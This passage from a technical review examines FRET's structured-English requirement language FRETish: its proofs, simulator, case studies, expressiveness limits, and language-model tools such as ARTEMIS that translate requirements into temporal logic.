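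Mavridou and colleagues also give what they call a formal proof of correctness, and they cite it as one reason to trust the formulas even though the testing is not exhaustive. The theorem shows only that the algorithm finishes and produces a well-formed PCTL* formula, one that follows the logic's grammar. It doesn't show that the formula has the right meaning, and for the probabilistic formulas the evidence for that is the testing. The formulas with "optional" were also well-formed, so the theorem would have held for the faulty version too.

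### Whether the sentence says what its author wanted

FRET explains requirements in English and diagrams, and also has a simulator in which users can try out traces. Giannakopoulou and colleagues modelled the simulator's display on the signal diagrams of digital electronics. The user switches signals on and off along a timeline, and FRET shows whether the requirement is true at each point. It calculates this from the generated formula, so users see what the analysis tools will check.

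The simulator could have exposed the weakness in the first section's requirement about wing-borne mode, but only if an engineer thought to try the right trace. In that trace, the aircraft stays in the mode above 90 knots for several time points, then leaves it at the same speed, and the requirement is still true.

The industrial partner in the work on probabilities found the simulator and the explanations very helpful, particularly for conditions and modes, whose exact meaning a new user might not guess. Still, Mavridou and colleagues spent about 30 hours over several months discussing with the partner whether 21 requirements had the intended meaning, even though the partner had expertise in formal logic.

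*Plenty to FRET About* describes a similar process for a robot that helps people get dressed. Two researchers turned 146 requirements in ordinary English into 117 in FRETish. A specialist in robot-assisted dressing checked each result against the intended behaviour, and a FRET expert checked the formalization. The researchers spent about ten hours with the specialist clarifying requirements. Some of the original wording had no exact meaning. For example, "timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another, based on the specialist's experience in the laboratory.

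Expert review can still miss a problem. One of the original requirements is that the robot detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". The FRETish version says that whenever there is a potential collision, the robot shall "with probability ≥ 0.9 immediately satisfy collision_detected". Under the published construction, the 0.9 has no effect, because "immediately" refers to the current state, where the probability can only be 0 or 1. Mavridou and colleagues chose not to put the probability directly before the response because of the same problem. The sentence therefore requires the robot to detect every potential collision, which is much stricter than 90%. The RTX runway requirement avoids the problem by requiring detection "at the next timepoint", which can have a probability between 0 and 1.

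## Why write requirements in structured rather than free English

To write in FRETish, engineers have to learn its fields and rephrase requirements they already have in ordinary English, and the result can still be wrong, as with the dressing robot's collision requirement. Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues argue in *Bridging the Gap Between Requirements and Model Analysis* that this effort is worthwhile because FRETish connects everyday requirements to the tools that verify them.

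The argument for structured English depends on four claims: free English can be read in several ways, engineers can't realistically be expected to write temporal logic, restricted English stays readable while giving each requirement one meaning, and most real requirements can be written in it. All four can be disputed, and language models that translate ordinary English have created new grounds for doing so.

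### Free English allows several readings

In one of the Lockheed Martin requirements from Mavridou's tutorial, a reading beyond the sensor limits "shall latch an autopilot pullup" if the system is supported, has no failures and is not under the pilot's control. The requirement does not specify whether the pullup, an automatic climb, must start at once or only within some time limit, a question raised in NASA slides on FRET about this set of requirements. "Latch" suggests that the pullup then stays on, but that could mean until the pilot takes over, until the sensor readings return to normal, or permanently.

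In *Automating Requirements Formalization* (2026), Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues asked three domain experts to list as many reasonable readings as they could for the requirements of three projects. Some requirements had only one reading, but the most ambiguous requirement for a medical ventilator had 64, and the most ambiguous from Lockheed Martin had 20. A real project team would probably disagree over far fewer readings, since these experts were looking for alternatives.

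Often, though, a requirement is vague because nobody has decided what the system should do, and no language can fix that. FRETish forces writers to choose but doesn't indicate which choice is right, as *Plenty to FRET About* acknowledges for words like "timely". Making the choice is still useful because a colleague can dispute "within 30 seconds", while a team can agree to "timely" without noticing that they mean different things by it.

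Choosing one reading can also lose information. One of the dressing robot's requirements was to listen for the user's speech while giving audio feedback, and another was to stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which only requires the robot to stop its feedback once it detects speech, so a robot that never detected speech would satisfy it. FRET has a comments field for the original wording, which is worth filling in for cases like this.

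Exact requirements also let FRET check whether a system could satisfy all of them together. For the dressing robot, FRET's check showed that a requirement to confirm ambiguous or risky commands immediately conflicts with two requirements to use several modes of interaction before confirming. This conflict would be easy to miss in ordinary English. But the check runs on the formulas, so it would work just as well on formulas from another source.

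### Whether engineers need to write temporal logic

*The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020) prints the past-time formula for requirements of the form "in this mode, when this happens, the software shall always satisfy that". The formula is thirteen lines long, and few engineers could write it by hand.

Language models weaken this argument because they can write the formula from ordinary English. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, add that structured English burdens the engineer, who has to learn the template language, its assumptions and its boundary cases. For example, a newcomer to FRETish would not guess that "when" applies only where its condition becomes true, or that a "within" deadline lapses if the mode ends first.

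Somebody still has to check what the model produces. Mendoza and colleagues point out that inspecting a temporal logic formula can be as hard as writing one, and that safety-critical fields such as avionics require human validation. So even if engineers stop writing formulas themselves, they could still use structured English to check the ones a model writes, provided they read the structured English correctly.

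### Whether FRETish is easy to read and write

The RTX partner in the work on probabilities was mostly positive about FRET. In comments that Mavridou and colleagues quote, the partner wrote that, after a short learning period, FRET makes formalization "accessible to typical engineers without much formal methods background", but warned about conditions and modes. This praise is weaker evidence than it looks because the partner already had expertise in formal logic, so the remark about typical engineers was a prediction, and because one of the paper's co-authors works at RTX.

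FRET's own developers had trouble too. In the Lockheed Martin study, Mavridou and colleagues needed three drafts for the roll angle requirement, and they discovered only by using the simulator that the first draft applied only at the points where its condition became true. They admit that turning the English into FRETish was "not always straightforward", but they credit FRET's explanations with helping them ensure that the sentences meant what they intended.

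In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account from other users. They used FRET for an aircraft engine controller, a ventilator, an inspection rover and a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages. They call FRETish intuitive, and their partners on the engine and the robot arm found that the diagrams and explanations helped them see their systems from different perspectives.

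They also complained that FRETish has no way to say "for all sensors" or "for some sensor", so they had to use naming conventions or extra variables. Changes of mode were awkward to express too. A requirement can naturally open with "In mode X the system shall", but the rest of the sentence can't refer to entering mode Y unless the writer adds a variable that tracks the mode.

Most of these users are close to the project. Marie Farrell also co-wrote the 2025 paper on probabilities and *Plenty to FRET About*, and the account of the four projects acknowledges Mavridou as a collaborator. Mavridou also worked with Ádám, López Miguel and colleagues on *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Programs Against Structured Natural Language Requirements* (2023), which combined FRET with PLCverif, CERN's tool for checking the controllers that run industrial equipment. These projects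 show that people can use FRETish, often with an expert available to help. A better test would measure how well engineers understand the same requirements in FRETish and in ordinary English, but nobody seems to have run one.

### How many real requirements fit

The ten Lockheed Martin problems are models of flight control and similar systems, with requirements written in ordinary English. Mavridou and colleagues could express and analyse most of the requirements, and they needed only seven of the 112 template keys FRET had at the time. All ten problems use [null, null, always], the key for "the system shall always satisfy", and six use no other key.

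So engineers may rarely need the combinations that are hardest to understand. But "shall always satisfy" can introduce any true-or-false expression, so a requirement can fit FRETish even when the engineer still has to write almost all of its content as a formula. For some requirements, the team also had to make the models' internal variables available because FRET's logic could not capture certain delays in the models.

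In the 2025 work on probabilities, Mavridou and colleagues collected 391 requirements from four sources and expressed 334 of them, or 85%.

| Source | Collected | Expressed | Reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of industrial requirements, 2008 | 133 | 108 | 22 bounded "until" or interval not starting at zero, 3 probability |
| Papers citing that survey | 199 | 175 | 12 bounded "until", 5 interval not starting at zero, 2 nested temporal operators, 5 probability |
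| Public benchmark for probabilistic tools | 38 | 30 | 7 bounded "until", 1 nested temporal operators |
| RTX | 21 | 21 | None |

A bounded "until" requires one thing to hold until another happens, and sets a time limit for the second to happen. FRETish has "until" and time limits but can't combine them. The intervals that failed are windows that open after a delay, and the nested operators fail because a FRETish response can't contain temporal operators. These limits account for 49 of the 57 failures, and FRETish had all of them before the probability field was added. The other eight failures involve one probability inside another. The paper's summary attributes only 44 failures to temporal limits, apparently because it leaves out the five interval failures in the second set.

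Mavridou and colleagues calculated the 85% after leaving out requirements that PCTL*, their target logic, can't express, such as those about rewards or long-run behaviour. They also elicited the RTX requirements with the company while working on the extension, which makes the perfect score on them less surprising.

The collection is also a weak test of modes. Five template keys cover 70% of the 334 requirements, and none of the five has a scope. Only 14 requirements use a scope, and seven of those come from RTX, whose engineers were surprised to see so few because modes are common in control software. The ventilator is a better test, since 72 of its 121 FRETish requirements have a scope. Farrell and colleagues started from 142 ventilator requirements and could not express some of the ones missing from the FRETish set. In their other three projects they expressed every requirement, but seven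 of the rover's 28 needed extra variables to stand in for "all" or "some".

### Language models that draft FRETish

*Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025) describes FRET with CoCoSim as the most advanced toolchain for turning English requirements into verification models in aerospace. It notes that people still have to rewrite each requirement in FRETish by hand, a step that a language model could do.

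Mavridou and colleagues argued in 2025 that asking a model for structured English first would work better than asking it for temporal logic directly. They had seen a significant improvement in one of their own projects, and they cited a gain of 18–43% from structured intermediate steps. But that figure comes from a study of translating program code, so it is weak evidence about requirements.

Mendoza, Mavridou, Andreas Katis and Caroline Trippel provided direct evidence in 2026 with a system called ARTEMIS. It uses a language model to split a requirement into pieces and draft several FRETish versions of each. In the autopilot requirement, the words about the pilot and the failures become a scope. "Exceeding sensor limits" becomes a condition with two versions, "upon limit" and "whenever limit". "Shall latch an autopilot pullup" has nine versions, including "immediately", "at next point" and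 "eventually".

The user first confirms that the pieces leave nothing out and add nothing. ARTEMIS then shows short traces for one piece at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each trace. For example, a trace might show the pullup off at the first point and on from the second. Accepting this trace rules out "immediately", while rejecting it rules out both "at next point" and "eventually".

ARTEMIS looks for a trace that about half of the remaining candidates allow, so that either answer removes about half of them. An older system, LTLTalk, picks traces that separate two candidates, so each answer may remove only one. With nine candidates, LTLTalk could need eight traces, while ARTEMIS needed three in this example. The example ends with "at next point pullup", which requires the pullup at a single point, so an engineer who takes "latch" to mean that the pullup stays on would need a different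 version.

Mendoza and colleagues tested the translations on 218 requirements from five datasets, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each method produced ten candidates per requirement and succeeded if at least one was equivalent to a formula that experts considered plausible. The table shows how many times more often ARTEMIS succeeded than the best competing method.

| Dataset | Requirements | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
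|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 121 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Robots in the nuclear industry | 46 | 1.57 | 1.73 |
| Lockheed Martin | 15 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| DeepSTL (several fields) | 14 | 1.08 | 1 |
| Thales positioning system | 22 | 1.33 | 2.83 |
| All five | 218 | 1.57 | 1.43 |

ARTEMIS used a different structured English, PSP, for the Thales requirements. The competing methods included direct prompting, models with extra training, and systems that break the translation into smaller steps.

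The test favours ARTEMIS in one respect, because every reference formula can be written in its structured English. A competitor would get no credit for a reasonable reading outside that language. But one competitor received the same templates as temporal logic formulas, without the English grammar, and ARTEMIS still did better overall, so the English wording seems to help the models. They were still far from reliable. On 101 requirements that one of the competing systems could not handle at all, ARTEMIS succeeded 61% of the time with Gemini and 27% with GPT-4.1.

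ARTEMIS also reduced the amount of checking. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it needed 2.52 times fewer traces than LTLTalk on average, and up to 10.83 times fewer for a single requirement. The maximum for any requirement was 11 traces with ARTEMIS and 93 with LTLTalk.

This comparison used a simulated user instead of people. The simulated user accepted or rejected each trace according to an expert's formula, so its answers contained no mistakes or inconsistencies. Mendoza and colleagues also added the experts' formulas to the candidates, which guaranteed a correct option. On its own, Gemini failed to produce a plausible version of 14% of the requirements within 1,000 attempts. For those requirements, a real user could answer every question correctly and still not get the right formula.

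### Language models that skip FRETish

Newcomb and Ochoa tested newer models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on direct translation from free English. They took 15 requirements from public software documents, gave six models two worked examples, and asked each model for five translations of every requirement. After judging the 450 formulas by hand, they concluded that general-purpose models now translate well enough to be useful in practice without special training. Nobody seems to have rerun ARTEMIS with models this strong, so its advantage over direct translation may have shrunk.

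Newcomb and Ochoa used their own formulas only as guides and accepted others that fitted the requirement. This is fair to the models, but a model can pass by giving a formula for a reasonable reading that the requirement's writer did not intend. So they also had the models explain which words correspond to which parts of the formula, and they discuss a tool that draws formulas as timelines. FRET offers similar explanations and diagrams, so an engineer who doesn't use FRETish still needs much of what FRET provides.

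Other systems accept free English but use a structured language internally. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes Req2LTL, in which a language model turns the requirement into a tree of scopes, relations and basic facts, and fixed rules convert the tree into a formula. On 112 spacecraft requirements, GPT-4o produced the right formula 88.4% of the time with the full system, 65.2% without the tree and 43.8% with a plain prompt. Even with the plain prompt, it identified 98.5% of the basic facts, so its main difficulty was combining them. Ma and colleagues left out requirements with explicit time limits, which FRETish can handle.

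*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) also uses an intermediate language, with a collection of 218,871 requirements and formulas, but its baselines are older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These systems support the idea that structure helps a model translate, but they don't show that engineers should have to write in a structured language or that the language should be FRETish.

Hu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Requirement Formalization using Large Language Models*, go further and use a language model to judge whether the formula matches the English. The model can catch a formula that contradicts the requirement, but if the requirement has two reasonable readings, it can't determine from the sentence alone which one the writer meant.

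One of the errors that Ma and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o concerns a requirement that, in a certain navigation mode, the output "will be set to" one of four types of computation. GPT-4o's formula requires this at every point in the mode, while the reference formula allows the output to come later. The experts may well have been right about the spacecraft, but the English supports both readings, just as it does for the autopilot pullup, so a stronger model would not necessarily produce the one they wanted.
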